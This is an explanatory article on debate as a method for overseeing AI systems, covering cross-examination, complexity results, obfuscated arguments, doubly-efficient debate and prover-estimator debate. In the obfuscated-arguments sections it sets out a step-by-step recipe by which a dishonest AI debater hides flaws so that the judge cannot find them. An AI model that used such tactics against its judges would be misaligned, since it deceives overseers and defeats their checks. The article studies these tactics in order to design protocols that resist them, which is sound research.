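Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many to list. The team instead adopted cross-examination. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater at that moment. The opponent can later question this copy, which has no information about what happened afterward.

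In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask such a copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy isn't told which step is under attack, so it can't choose the meaning that would protect that step. If it usually says the word means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from the ice's displacement to the spill. If it usually says the air is included, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks. If the answers vary, the honest debater can ask several times and show the judge two conflicting answers. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time.

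Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human debaters imitated the rule. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters went back to the original statement, settled what it meant and replayed the debate from there. This depended on good faith, since a debater who was losing could have kept asking to go back.

Barnes and colleagues also worried about using cross-examination in training, because they suspected that the game has no equilibrium. A dishonest debater does best if all its copies give the same answer but its opponent can't predict that answer. However, the opponent is a copy of the same model, so anything that lets the copies coordinate also lets the opponent predict them.

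### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class like NP except that the proof of a "yes" answer can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

In the PSPACE game, Alice wrote out complete snapshots of a computer's memory, and Bob kept choosing the half of the run that contained an illegal step. If a single snapshot is longer than the whole debate, Alice can only describe it loosely, and many different snapshots may fit her description of the halfway point. Some of them follow legally from the start of the disputed stretch and others lead legally to its end, but none does both. Alice can then defend whichever half Bob challenges by claiming she meant a snapshot that makes that half legal.

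Cross-examination takes this freedom away. Bob can ask for any single bit of any snapshot from a copy of Alice from the start of the game, which has no information about which part of the run is in dispute. If the copies answer consistently, their answers define a complete record of the run. No one could write this record down, but it is as fixed as if Alice had published it. Bob can predict the copies' answers because he is the same model, so he can find an illegal step in the record and direct the debate to that step.

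The judge then reads only the few bits involved in that step. If Alice changes one of them at the last moment, Bob asks earlier copies of her the same question several times and shows the judge the contradiction. In the same way, Alice can defend a true claim whose proof is exponentially long without anyone writing out the proof.

Like the PSPACE theorem, this result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can search an exponentially long record for one bad step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that this assumption leaves open whether real models could debate this way, and whether limits on computing power favor the liar.

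### Obfuscated arguments

The human debates suggested that some false arguments have flaws that neither debater can find. In one, Barnes played both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. Without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could use the pipes to build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, and argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted farther. On the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

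A judge might still have found the point about perpetual motion more convincing. But the judge would then have been comparing the overall strength of two arguments, and debate is supposed to make that unnecessary.

Irving and others had already pointed out that perfect play might require more computing power than any debater has. Barnes and Christiano added that dishonest debaters can often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the mistakes are. There are only a few mistakes, and the argument is too long to search for them.

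They give roughly this recipe for constructing one:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Find a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would be useful to you if it were false and everyone accepted it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
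5. Defend each of these two statements in the same way, and keep going.

The mistake is in the subclaim if the subclaim is false, and in the step from the subclaim to the answer if it is true. The opponent doesn't know which, and has to guess again at the next level. Eventually the dishonest debater either is defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that another falsehood is easy to defend.

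### A number with no factors

Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product can be extremely hard. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two such primes. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that a number like this isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for finding the factors.

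Suppose Alice claims RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither range contains a factor. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that she is wrong about at least one range. If the number were 91, he would choose the range containing 7. With RSA-2048, he can't tell which range to choose unless he can factor the number.

Alice divides each range so that the smaller factor is about equally likely to be on either side. It takes roughly a thousand rounds to reach a single number. If Bob guesses every time, his chance of ending up at the factor is about 1 in 2<sup>1000</sup>. He will almost certainly arrive at a number that doesn't divide RSA-2048, and the judge will see that Alice's last claim is correct.

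Alice doesn't know the factors either. She has run the same test and knows her answer is false, but she didn't need to find the flaw in her argument to hide it.

### One false statement in four

Barnes and Christiano's other example uses only elementary logic. Alice wants to defend a statement F, which both debaters know is false. She picks three unrelated statements, A, B and C, each with a 50% chance of being true as far as either debater knows. "A ⇒ F" means "if A, then F", and in logic it is false only when A is true and F is false.

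Alice argues that A is true and that A ⇒ F. Together these imply F, so one of them must be false. She then supports each with two more statements:

- For A, she claims (1) B ⇒ A, and (2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A.
- For A ⇒ F, she claims (3) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F), and (4) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F).

Exactly one of the four is false, and which one it is depends on facts that neither debater knows:

| Is A true? | What else matters | The false statement |
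|---|---|---|
| Yes | C is true | 3 |
| Yes | C is false | 4 |
| No | B is true | 1 |
| No | B is false | 2 |

For example, if A and C are both true, then A ⇒ F is false, because F is false. Statement 3 is then an implication with a true premise and a false conclusion, so it is false. The other three statements are true.

Each row of the table is equally likely, so Bob has a one in four chance of picking the false statement. Alice can split all four statements again in the same way, using new unknowns. The number of statements doubles each time, but only one is false. After ten levels there are 1,024 statements, and Bob can truthfully say only that each has a 99.9% chance of being correct.

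### What the judge sees

Bob could reply with a proof of his own. In the factoring debate, he can show that RSA-2048 fails the primality test and then prove that the test is reliable. But Alice can copy his complaint and say that his proof contains a mistake she can't find.

Whether a long argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees one debater say that it is sound and another say that it contains a hidden flaw. Every step of an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step of an obfuscated one. If one of 1,024 statements is false, the judge would have to check 512 of them to have an even chance of finding it.

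A judge can't identify the dishonest argument by its length or complexity, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano began mapping out two honest physics arguments to compare them. With less than half the work done, each argument already had around 30 claims. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim. Barnes and Christiano thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

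Checking whether a debater's argument matches the reasoning that led to the answer doesn't help either. An expert may reach an answer through shortcuts and intuition, and then have to build a quite different argument for a layperson.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, but the evidence for this is informal. Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with a number of such arguments and "eyeballed them", but had not firmly established that the tactic works in general. They also hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues later made a stronger claim than Barnes had, writing that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and might be what debaters tend toward in some settings.

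### What limited debaters can establish

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters can solve only problems in P, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA (Merlin-Arthur). MA is a version of NP in which the checker can make random choices and sometimes makes mistakes. Merlin supplies a polynomial-length proof, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time. Arthur must accept at least one proof of a true claim more than two-thirds of the time, and he must accept any given proof of a false claim less than a third of the time.

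This is far below NEXP. Debate reaches the higher classes only if the opponent knows where to look for the flaw, and an opponent who can only guess adds no more than random choice would.

In practice, a judge could trust two kinds of argument. Some are short enough that the debaters or the judge would find even a single flaw. Others are robust enough to fail only if many steps are wrong. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and its conclusion holds unless at least 100 of them are false. If the conclusion is wrong, checking 30 steps at random has about a 96% chance of finding a false one. If one false step is enough to ruin the argument, and only one step is false, 30 checks have only a 3% chance of finding it.

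Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified in either way. Experts can often be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check at every step. For instance, a physicist may have learned from experience that thinking about energy usually works better than thinking about forces. To defend this in a debate, an AI system could claim that the method worked on the first half of its training examples and that it worked on the second half, then invite its opponent to challenge either claim. But neither debater is likely to remember how the method did on each example.

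*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 post, ranks supervision methods by the problems they could solve under perfect play. One reader concluded that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, then no machine can achieve perfect play, and proofs about it don't show that real systems are safe. Another reader objected that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, while people and machines face problems of particular sizes. A person can solve a small example of a problem in NP but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P. The complexity class MA is therefore a guide to where debate will run into trouble, but we can't use it to tell how long an argument can be before that happens.

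### Could better rules solve the problem?

**Debating whether the argument is suspicious.** One reader of "Debate update" suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. This would probably work in the factoring example, so Barnes and Christiano didn't think the example would really defeat debate. Bob can explain that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. If Alice can't find a mistake in his proof, there probably isn't one, but his failure to find a factor doesn't show that her argument is right. Judges could therefore refuse to accept arguments like hers.

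Physics is less clear-cut. Barnes and Christiano agreed that the reader's suggestion was the obvious next step, but an expert's suspicion may be just a feeling that an approach will get messy, which is hard to defend in a debate. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics might look fishy, but that a layperson would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics. Mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, so even experts can't always tell when they should expect to have found a flaw.

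Another reader proposed that both debaters write complete arguments before the debate begins, so that each can quote the other's unsupported or contradictory statements. The reply was that this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but that it covers only arguments short enough to write down, so it doesn't get beyond the complexity class MA. Barnes and Christiano also noted that if the debaters can write out and check everything, a model trained to imitate a human checker could read both arguments without any complicated debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later built a protocol around complete written arguments.

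The 2019 rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't point to a mistake, which lets an obfuscated argument win because neither debater can find its flaw. But if debaters could win just by insisting that there is a mistake somewhere, a dishonest debater could defeat any long honest argument the same way. The judge could instead declare a draw, but Buhl and colleagues describe forcing a draw as the purpose of an obfuscated argument in earlier protocols. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about draws as much as defeats, because a method that always ends in a draw is useless.

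*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post on the theory of debate, explores a different requirement, that Alice show she can solve the kind of problem her argument depends on. In the factoring debate, Bob secretly picks two large primes and multiplies them. He then gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice and asks whether it has a factor in a range that he knows contains one. If the copy says no, Bob reveals the factor and wins.

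This requires Bob to make up problems that he secretly knows the answers to and that Alice can't distinguish from the ones in the real debate. For some puzzles based on cryptographic functions, producing even one puzzle together with its solution is too hard. Alice's copy could also answer "I don't know". That would count against her only if the judge had reason to think Bob's problem was about as hard as the original, and according to the post's reply to this objection, nobody had found a useful way to make "about as hard" precise.

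How much this matters depends on how common severe obfuscation is. One commenter on the post pointed out that the liar has to spread the chance of error across many claims, which is easy with factors but might be recognizably difficult on other subjects. The reply was that mild cases are probably common, since Alice may often know that more work would turn up a better answer than hers. Giving Bob more time or computing power can settle most of these mild cases. Factoring is different because there is almost no partial progress to make between knowing nothing and finding the factor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still listed obfuscated arguments as an unsolved problem for debate. Two protocols, published in 2023 and 2025, try to address them by changing what the debaters must write down or estimate.

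## Can honesty win if the whole argument is written out?

An obfuscated argument works because it is too long for anyone to search for its flaw. If a debater has to write out every step and the opponent can check them all, the argument no longer works. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol called doubly-efficient debate, so named because the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power and the judge needs far less.

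The intended tasks include drafting laws and contracts, where misplaced commas have cost governments and companies millions of dollars. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds the case of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York laws that gave him enormous power, more than the legislators who passed them realized. To be sure that a model's draft contained nothing similar, expert lawyers would have to read all of it, and the draft might be only one of many training examples.

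### The judge as a black box

In the PSPACE theorem, the judge is an algorithm, but nobody can write an algorithm that decides whether a contract is fair or a study is badly designed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore represent human judgment as an oracle. A program can send the oracle a question and get back "yes" or "no" in one step, but it can't see how the oracle reached the answer. An oracle can also represent a web search or a sensor reading.

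In this model, the judge is a simple program that reads parts of the debate and can consult the oracle, which in practice means asking a person. The debaters can consult the oracle too, but they do it by predicting what a person would say. Predictions take no human time, so the theory counts only the judge's questions.

A black box rules out some of the best-known ways to check a powerful but untrusted adviser. According to a 1992 theorem, a judge can settle any question in PSPACE with one adviser and no opponent. The method turns the question into algebra. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "A and B" becomes A × B, and the judge tests the adviser's formulas at random values such as A = 17. Two different formulas of this kind agree at very few values, so a random test almost always exposes a false one.

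This method fails if one step of the program is to ask a person whether a study is flawed. The method needs a formula for each step that also works for numbers other than 0 (no) and 1 (yes), and there is no such formula for a person's answer. The 1992 theorem is false for programs that can consult certain oracles, which are black boxes that answer questions. Debate avoids the problem because it ends with the judge checking one actual step of the program, and if that step is a question for a person, the judge asks it.

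A result "relativizes" if it still holds when everyone can consult the same black box. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) as saying that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

### One debater writes and the other points

The protocol starts with a program that the debaters and the judge all know. It can be a set of instructions in plain language, and some steps can be questions for the oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions tell the model to find the relevant studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws and combine the results of the rest. The debate then has three steps:

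1. Alice writes out a trace, which is a record of every step of the program, including her prediction of each human answer.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't. The judge consults a person only if the step is a question for the oracle.

For a small example, suppose the score starts at zero. The instructions say to add 1 for each sound study that found a benefit, subtract 1 for each sound study that found none, and ignore flawed studies. The answer is "yes" if the final score is above zero. There are three studies, and the third found a benefit but had no control group, so people would call it flawed. The correct score is zero and the correct answer is "no". Alice wants the answer to be "yes", so she writes this:

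| Line | What Alice writes | What it depends on | Is the step correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study 1 is sound | Human judgment | Yes |
| 2 | Study 1 found a benefit, so the score is 1 | Line 1 | Yes |
| 3 | Study 2 is sound | Human judgment | Yes |
| 4 | Study 2 found no benefit, so the score is 0 | Lines 2 and 3 | Yes |
| 5 | Study 3 is sound | Human judgment | No |
| 6 | Study 3 found a benefit, so the score is 1 | Lines 4 and 5 | Yes |
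| 7 | The score is above zero, so the answer is "yes" | Line 6 | Yes |

Bob points to line 5. The judge asks a person whether study 3 is sound, the person says no, and Bob wins. Line 7 contains the wrong answer, but it follows from line 6, so Bob would lose if he pointed to it. Alice could instead have admitted the flaw in line 5 and miscalculated the score in line 6. Bob would then have pointed to line 6, and the judge could have seen the mistake without asking anyone.

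If Alice defends a wrong answer, her trace must contain a mistake, because a trace with no false steps ends in the correct answer. Bob can find the mistake by running the program himself and comparing each line of her trace with his. This takes him no longer even if Alice has spent years choosing her lie. Brown-Cohen and colleagues could therefore prove that the honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Their proof makes precise the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

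Writing out the whole argument changes what happens when Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048 is prime. If the program is a primality test, she has to falsify a step, and Bob finds it by running the test himself. If the program tries every possible factor, the trace is too long for her to write out.

Suppose that the program takes T steps and that no question for the oracle is longer than l bits. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the theorem gives these three costs, ignoring constant factors:

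| Cost | How it grows | With a million steps and 1,000-bit questions |
|---|---|---|
| Each honest debater's time | T log T | About 20 million operations |
| The judge's time | l log T | About 20,000 operations |
| Human judgments | Constant | At most 1 |

The factor of log T comes from keeping track of locations in the trace. The number of human judgments doesn't depend on T, so reviewing a thousand studies takes no more judgments than reviewing three.

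People would settle disputed steps only during training. When the model is in use, Bob would still check Alice's traces, and users would rely on her answer unless he objected. In the 2018 proposal, by contrast, the trained model could answer questions without a debate.

### When people give different answers

Real people disagree about whether a study is flawed, and the same person may answer differently on different days. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also analyze an oracle that answers "yes" with some probability. The correct answer is then the one the program would reach at least two-thirds of the time if real people answered its questions.

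Alice now writes down a probability for each human answer, but the trace can't continue without a definite answer. The debaters choose that answer at random together, because letting Alice choose it would bring back the problem of rigged random events that Irving and colleagues left open in 2018.

Suppose Alice says there is a 75% chance that a person would call a study flawed. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1, then they add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the numbers are 0.6 and 0.9, the result is 0.5, which is below 0.75, so the trace records the study as flawed. As long as one number is random and the other debater can't see it in advance, neither debater can steer the result. Cross-examination keeps the numbers independent, because each debater gets the other's number from a separate copy.

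Bob can challenge any of Alice's probabilities. The judge then puts the question to many people, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to the probability she gave.

Errors too small for the judge to detect can still add up. Suppose a program asks 100 questions and answers "yes" only if all 100 replies are "yes". If people say "yes" to each question 99% of the time, the program answers "yes" 36.6% of the time. If the figure for each question rises to 99.1%, the program's rises to 40.5%, a change 39 times as large. The theorem limits this effect by requiring that a small shift in every answer's probability change the program's result by less than a number K times that shift.

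The number of human judgments grows with K², so the protocol saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T. An honest debater is guaranteed to win only 60% of debates on average, but if the debate is repeated 101 times, the majority verdict is right about 98% of the time.

The constants are far from practical. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires Alice's probability to be within 1/600 of the judge's estimate, and the judge needs about 20 million human answers to make that estimate. A more careful proof could presumably reduce this number. As it stands, the theorem shows that human effort doesn't have to grow with the length of the argument, but not that the amount required is feasible.

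### When the model has to find the solution

So far, someone has given Alice the instructions. The researcher might instead just ask whether caffeine helps students learn, and leave Alice to devise a plan and carry it out. Alice then starts by writing down her plan and her reasons for each part. The program that everyone knows is now very general. It checks that every part of the plan is clearly justified, then follows the plan. Alice writes a trace of this program, and Bob can object to a step in the plan, its justification or its execution.

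Defending a plan takes much the same amount of work as before, but this doesn't include the work of finding one, because the theorem assumes that Alice already has a good plan. If she loses, either her plan was bad or she carried it out badly, but a better plan may exist.

### What the protocol requires

Doubly-efficient debate works only if Alice can write down the entire argument and people could, in principle, check all of it. A judge who reads one line relies on Bob having been able to examine every line.

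Such an argument may always exist, because a model's reasoning and human judgment are both computations, and most computer scientists believe that any ordinary computer can simulate another with only a polynomial slowdown. But a polynomial slowdown can be enormous. If a model finds an answer in a million steps and the version that people can check takes the square of that, Alice has to write out a trillion steps. The debaters could try to explore the argument without writing it out, but that would make obfuscated arguments possible again.

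The debaters also have to predict human answers very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that real models may not be able to do this, and they leave open what happens if the predictions are only approximately right.

Human mistakes also remain a problem, as they were for the judge who believed that 9 is prime. The theorem defines a correct step as one that people would approve, so repeating the question doesn't help if most people make the same mistake. In slides from 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left systematic human errors to future work. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats such errors as a weak point of debate and discusses protocol changes that might partly compensate for them.

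### How much the judge has to read

The number of human judgments is one measure of the judge's effort. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies another, called debate query complexity. This is the fewest bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of reaching the right verdict.

A circuit is a network of simple components called gates, each of which combines two bits into one. When a circuit can answer the question, Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. In a circuit with s gates, the judge reads about log₂ s bits to learn which gate Bob means, then three more for the gate's two inputs and its output. The total is at most log₂ s + 3, or about 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion.

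The same trick works for every problem in PSPACE, which includes everything that a debate of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge can decide. The debaters first play the original 2018 game, which ends with the judge running a polynomial-time check on the transcript. Alice then writes out the steps of that check, and Bob points to a mistake in them. The judge has to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. The trick also works for PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class in which the computer also receives a limited amount of advice that depends only on n.

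The judge can't do much better. After reading one bit, the judge has two possible places to look next, after two bits it has four, and so on. If every bit of the question could affect the answer, the judge must be able to reach all n of them, which requires reading at least log₂ n bits. Choosing at random where to look reduces this number by at most about three, even if the judge may be wrong a third of the time.

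For a question a million bits long, the minimum is about 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that roughly 20 bits are needed however complex the problem is, but their theorem guarantees only some multiple of log n, where n is the question's length in bits, and the multiple can depend on the problem. Proving that a problem needs many more than 20 bits would be hard. Proving that a problem in NP needs even log₂ n + 6 bits would show that any circuit for it needs at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound they could cite for such problems was about 5n.

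These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so they don't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. They also leave out the human-judgment oracle. A person can't assess a study by looking at one bit of it, and it's still an open question how many bits a judge needs when some steps depend on human values.

### What the second debater contributes

In the caffeine example, Bob only reruns the program and looks for a difference. A judge willing to do the same work wouldn't need him. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, October 2026) proves that this holds for any debate in which the honest opponent is efficient.

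They construct a new judge that uses the honest Bob's strategy against Alice, then gives the verdict the original judge would have given. If Alice's claim is true, she can beat any opponent, including the simulated Bob. If it is false, the simulated Bob beats her, just as the honest Bob would have. An argument between one adviser and a judge therefore has the same guarantees as the debate.

However, the new judge has to do Bob's work as well as its own, including asking the oracle his questions. Bob could predict what people would say about each study, but the judge has to consult the oracle, so a review of a thousand studies might need a thousand human judgments instead of one. The construction also doesn't cover the original 2018 game, where the honest opponent may need unlimited computing power.

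So when the honest opponent is efficient, the second debater reduces the work of checking, but doesn't let a judge verify anything they couldn't verify with polynomially more work. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that a single adviser can't provide the same reduction in general. Suppose a conclusion depends on a thousand human answers and would change if any one of them were different. If a dishonest adviser misreports one answer, a few random checks will probably miss it, but an honest opponent can point it out.

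The saving depends on having such an opponent. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally able models with the right incentives, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They show that one adviser is enough if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it holds even if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. The adviser first sends a short code computed from all the answers, so that it can't change them later, and the judge then spot-checks a few. If the conclusion can survive errors in 1% of the answers, this takes on the order of 100 human judgments, however many answers there are. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) makes these protocols more efficient by returning the adviser to an earlier state and questioning it again.

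Chen and colleagues argue that conclusions based on fallible human judgment should be robust anyway, and suggest achieving this by asking several people each question. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but it may not help against a dishonest adviser. If the conclusion depends on every one of a thousand questions, the adviser can misreport all the replies to one of them. Only a thousandth of the replies are then misreported, so the judge still needs about a thousand checks to find one.

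Chiesa and colleagues propose another method that doesn't need an honest opponent. The oracle attaches a digital signature to each answer, so the adviser can prove that an answer is genuine without the judge asking the oracle again. This could work well for a database, which can easily sign millions of answers. If the oracle is a person, though, someone has to answer every question the program asks and sign each answer, whereas in a debate the models predict nearly all of those answers.

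## Can honesty win when the argument is too long to write out?

If an argument is too long for doubly-efficient debate, the debaters have to explore it one branch at a time, and Alice can again hide a flaw that neither of them can find. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol in which Bob only has to estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

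One example is a software change that puts all the code for a task into one giant function. A reviewer who can't point to a bug can still truthfully say that the function as a whole probably doesn't work and that any particular line is probably fine.

### The rules of prover-estimator debate

Alice is the "prover" and Bob is the "estimator". Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that her answer is correct. Each round then goes as follows:

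1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. It can depend on which of the earlier subclaims are true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim. Alice splits it in turn, and Bob estimates the new subclaims.

Bob's new estimates imply a probability for the claim Alice just split. Alice wins the difference between this and his earlier probability from Bob if she named the right direction, and loses it to him if she named the wrong one. In the last round, the judge decides whether the final subclaim is true, and Bob's estimate of it is scored the same way.

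The stakes rise each round, so the judge's ruling counts most. Alice also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger when Bob thinks her answer is more probable.

### Why hiding a flaw stops paying

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. In earlier versions of debate, her opponent, Bob, had to choose one subclaim to attack. He would have picked a true one 99 times out of 100, and Alice would have won.

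Under the new rules, Bob says that the main claim is false and that each subclaim has a 99% chance of being true. His estimates are consistent, because he expects exactly one subclaim to be false. Alice then has to pick a subclaim and say which way Bob is wrong. If the judge rules on it immediately, with one point at stake, she can expect the following:

| Alice says that Bob's 99% is | If the subclaim is true (99% of the time) | If it is false (1% of the time) | Her average gain |
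|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | Gains 0.01 | Loses 0.99 | 0 |
| Too high | Loses 0.01 | Gains 0.99 | 0 |

Alice is still right about her subclaim 99 times out of 100, but being right now gains her very little. If she splits it into 100 more, Bob can say that each has a 99.99% chance of being true, and her average gain is zero again. She has also lost the reward at the start, because Bob gave her answer no chance of being correct. With q subclaims instead of 100, Bob's estimate for each is off by only 1/q if the subclaim is true. In the factoring example, he now needs only a rough idea of how likely each range is to contain a factor, so he doesn't have to find one.

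If Alice knew which subclaim was false, she could choose it, say Bob's estimate was too high, and gain 0.99. Irving confirmed in reply to a reader that the protocol assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. He thought Alice shouldn't be able to hide anything from a similar model that can see her reasoning. But if she is a different or stronger model, she may be able to steer the debate in ways Bob can't defend against.

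### What honest debaters can count on

An honest Alice has the opposite problem. Suppose her claim and all 100 of her subclaims are true. Bob can give the same estimates as before, 0% for the claim and 99% for each subclaim. The estimates are still consistent, and although Bob is completely wrong about the claim, he is off by only one percentage point on each subclaim.

Alice therefore needs a stable argument, in which small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the claim. The parameter ρ measures how much errors can grow. If Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most one percentage point, any probability for the claim that is consistent with them is off by at most ρ points. In the argument with 100 essential subclaims, ρ is 100.

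Suppose instead that ρ is 4 and that Alice splits her claim only once. The stakes are 1/16 of a point at the start, 1/4 for the consistency check and 1 for the judge's ruling. Her claim is true, but Bob gives it only a 60% chance. This costs Alice 0.4 × 1/16, or 0.025 points. Bob can continue in two ways:

- He can estimate the subclaims accurately. They then imply that the claim is certain, which contradicts his 60%, and Alice gains 0.4 × 1/4, or 0.1 points.
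- He can keep his estimates consistent. At least one subclaim must then be off by 0.4 ÷ 4, or ten percentage points. Alice picks that one, and the judge's ruling earns her 0.1 points.

Either way, Bob loses four times what his lie gained him. If an honest Alice has a stable argument and knows the correct answer to every subclaim in it, she can expect at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> points with d levels of splitting, whatever Bob does. This is the protocol's completeness guarantee.

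The soundness guarantee limits what Alice can earn by lying. Whatever strategy she uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average reward to roughly 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> times the share of questions she answers correctly. If she answers 80% correctly, she earns about 80% of what she could earn by always being right.

The proof constructs Bob's reply by repeated correction. Bob starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. If Alice can tell, on average, in which direction his estimates are wrong, he adjusts them to remove her advantage. After a limited number of adjustments, she has no large advantage left. Bob's estimates may still be far from the truth on particular questions, but Alice can't tell in which direction. Nobody could follow this procedure in practice, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good reply of limited size exists,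 but training would have to find it by other means.

Even a reply of limited size can require a lot of computation from Bob. His computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, because he needs a probability for every combination of true and false answers. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, but 99 have more than 10<sup>29</sup>, so Alice has to keep each split small. Bob's computation also grows with the square of the precision he needs. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, an honest Alice may earn only 1/4,096 of a point, and Bob has to keep any gains she doesn't deserve well below that. Squaring 4,096 gives a factor of about 17 million in his computation.

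Together, the two guarantees make honesty a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then plays his best response. Suppose Alice's arguments are stable for 99% of questions and she knows all the answers she needs for 99%. If both debaters play close enough to the equilibrium, she answers fewer than 5% of questions incorrectly.

These guarantees treat the judge's ruling as the truth. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if people always rated claims with negative wording as improbable. Alice, who writes the subclaims and chooses among them, could then force Bob either to disagree with the judge or to contradict himself. Irving replied that such a bias could make it unsafe even to evaluate every branch in full, without any of the shortcuts used in debate.

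### The mistake in the first version

In July 2026, the protocol's designers corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability. In the 2025 version, an argument was stable if errors shrank on the way from the subclaims to the claim. Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the example of an argument in which 90% confidence in each subclaim should lead to 95% confidence in the claim.

Suppose three studies support a claim, and the claim is true if at least two of them are sound. In fact all three are sound, but Bob gives each a 90% chance of being sound. If he treats them as independent, his estimates imply a 97% chance that the claim is true. His error is then three points on the claim, compared with ten on each study.

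But Bob could instead say that study 1 has a 90% chance of being sound, and that the other two are sound exactly when study 1 is. Each study still has a 90% chance overall, but now so does the claim, and Bob's error hasn't shrunk.

The original definition considered only cases where all of Bob's conditional estimates were nearly right. Here some of them are completely wrong, since he says that study 2 is certainly unsound if study 1 is unsound. The protocol checks Bob's estimates for consistency by drawing random answers from them, so study 1 comes up unsound in only one debate in ten. In the other nine, Alice has no chance to challenge the wrong estimates.

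The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability and allows Bob's errors to occur together, so ρ is at least 1 if the claim depends on its subclaims at all. The original theorem used a ρ of 1/2 and guaranteed an honest Alice a reward of roughly 1/n for a question of length n. The corrected version guarantees her 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, which shrinks as her argument becomes more sensitive or needs more levels.

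### Choosing a subclaim at random

The corrected definition matches fractional block sensitivity, a quantity computer scientists already used to study how many questions a checker has to ask. In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* used this quantity to design a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In the new protocol, Bob doesn't have to estimate how likely any claim is to be true.

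Its running example is an AI system that has carried out a social science project. Suppose Alice claims that one of the project's statistical assumptions is justified, and everyone agrees to accept the claim if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them qualify.

If the assumption isn't justified, at most 49 papers qualify, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which are wrong, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a false one. Here ρ is 66/17, or about 4.

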